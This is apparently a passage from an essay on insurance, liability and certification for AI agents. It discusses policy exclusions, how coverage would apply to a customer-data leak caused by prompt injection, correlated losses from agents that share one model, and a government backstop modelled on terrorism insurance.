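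A court should excuse the first certifier anyway if it was not negligent, so the main benefit would be certainty. That could be worth a lot to a small laboratory that can't afford a 16-year lawsuit. But a certifier might do only what the list required, even after attackers had changed their methods. The list would need frequent updates, and someone independent of the certifiers would have to write them.

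American lawmakers have not settled who should pay for harm from the most capable AI systems. Mondaq reported in autumn 2026 that the competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon. Some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield for AI developers because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risk. The same argument applies to certifiers, although they don't decide how a system is built and can only refuse to approve it.

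### What the insurance would leave unpaid

The retailer's policies may cover less of the leak than it assumed. The 2,369 generative AI exclusions that Bloomberg Law counted were in general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage. A data leak is more likely to fall under a cyber policy, which an exclusion in the general liability policy need not affect. But if the retailer's agent gave a customer dangerous advice about a heater, the retailer would rely on its general liability policy, and the exclusion could remove the cover.

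Separate AI policies fill some of these gaps, but their wording can leave it unclear whether they cover prompt injection. Cowbell's planned policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. In the leak, the retailer had given the agent permission to read customer records, and an attacker got it to send them to the wrong person. Whether the agent exceeded its authority depends on how the policy defines authority. The retailer should agree on that definition with its insurer before buying the policy.

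After a summer of reported AI incidents, Mondaq wrote in autumn 2026 that insurers were still considering how much AI risk they were willing to cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may use the exclusions they have requested, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from leading AI companies. A quick decision would help the retailer even if the exclusions are allowed, because a company that knows it is uninsured can buy a separate policy or restrict what its agent can do. If regulators refused the exclusions, however, some insurers would probably raise their prices or stop covering companies that use agents.

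State insurance regulators may also learn more about the certifiers. They are preparing a standard set of questions about how insurers use AI, which 12 states began testing in March 2026. Mondaq notes that the questions could indirectly regulate managing general agents, the kind of company that AIUC planned to become. But the questions mainly cover the AI that insurers use in their own business, so regulators would not learn from them whether AIUC's tests of a customer-service agent were any good.

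Some losses would be difficult to insure even with perfectly worded policies. An insurer with 10,000 retailers, each with a 2% annual chance of a $200,000 claim, expects 200 claims a year, costing $40 million in total. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14 claims, so the insurer can plan for about 160 to 240 claims in nearly every year.

That calculation fails if the agents all run on the same model or rely on the same filter. A model update that made half of the agents easy to trick could produce 5,000 claims at once, costing $1 billion. The insurer would need about $1 billion available every year in case this happened. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost $80 million a year, or $8,000 per retailer, even in years without such a failure. That is twice the $4,000 that each retailer's ordinary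 claims cost.

The insurer could instead limit what it pays for any single event. With a limit of $200 million, each retailer would receive 20 cents for each dollar it lost. The policy would be affordable because it would leave retailers to bear most of the loss from such an event, which is the kind of loss they are least able to absorb together.

Harm can also exceed what a company and its insurance policy can pay. If an AI developer has $50 million in assets and a policy with a $10 million limit, and its system causes $2 billion of harm, victims can recover at most $60 million, or 3%. A precaution that halved the harm would have saved the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no financial reason to ask a certifier to check for that precaution.

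### Should the state pay for the largest losses?

A government could agree to pay part of the losses above a certain amount. The United States set up such a backstop for terrorism in 2002, after many insurers had stopped covering it. For AI, insurers might pay the first $500 million of losses from one event, and the government 80% of the rest. In the $1 billion example, insurers would pay $600 million and the government $400 million. Insurers would need much less capital, so they could charge less for cover.

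Supporters of a government backstop can argue that a government is better placed than an insurer to survive a year of very large losses, because it can borrow and spread the cost over decades. If insurers stay in the market, they also keep collecting claims data and asking customers to take precautions. Without a backstop, the government may have to compensate victims anyway, without having agreed on rules or collected premiums in advance.

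The case against a government backstop is that taxpayers would be subsidising a risk that AI companies choose to take. Developers might release systems sooner if somebody else paid for the worst outcomes. Insurers would have less reason to test agents or to stop their customers from all depending on one model, just as an insurer with a lot of reinsurance does. The government could charge for its protection, but it has no better data than insurers to set a fair price. A backstop would also do nothing for a company whose policy excludes AI, unless the law required insurers to offer the cover.

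A government backstop seems easier to justify for failures that hit thousands of careful companies at once than for a single agent's ordinary mistakes, which insurers can price as their data improve. To limit the subsidy to careful companies, the government could require them to have their agents independently certified. Certifiers would then be in much the same position as UL in Virginia, where an official could rely on UL's listing to decide which extinguishers were suitable. Companies would have more reason to seek a certificate, even a poor one, but a certifier that issued one carelessly would find it harder to argue that nobody was supposed to rely on it.
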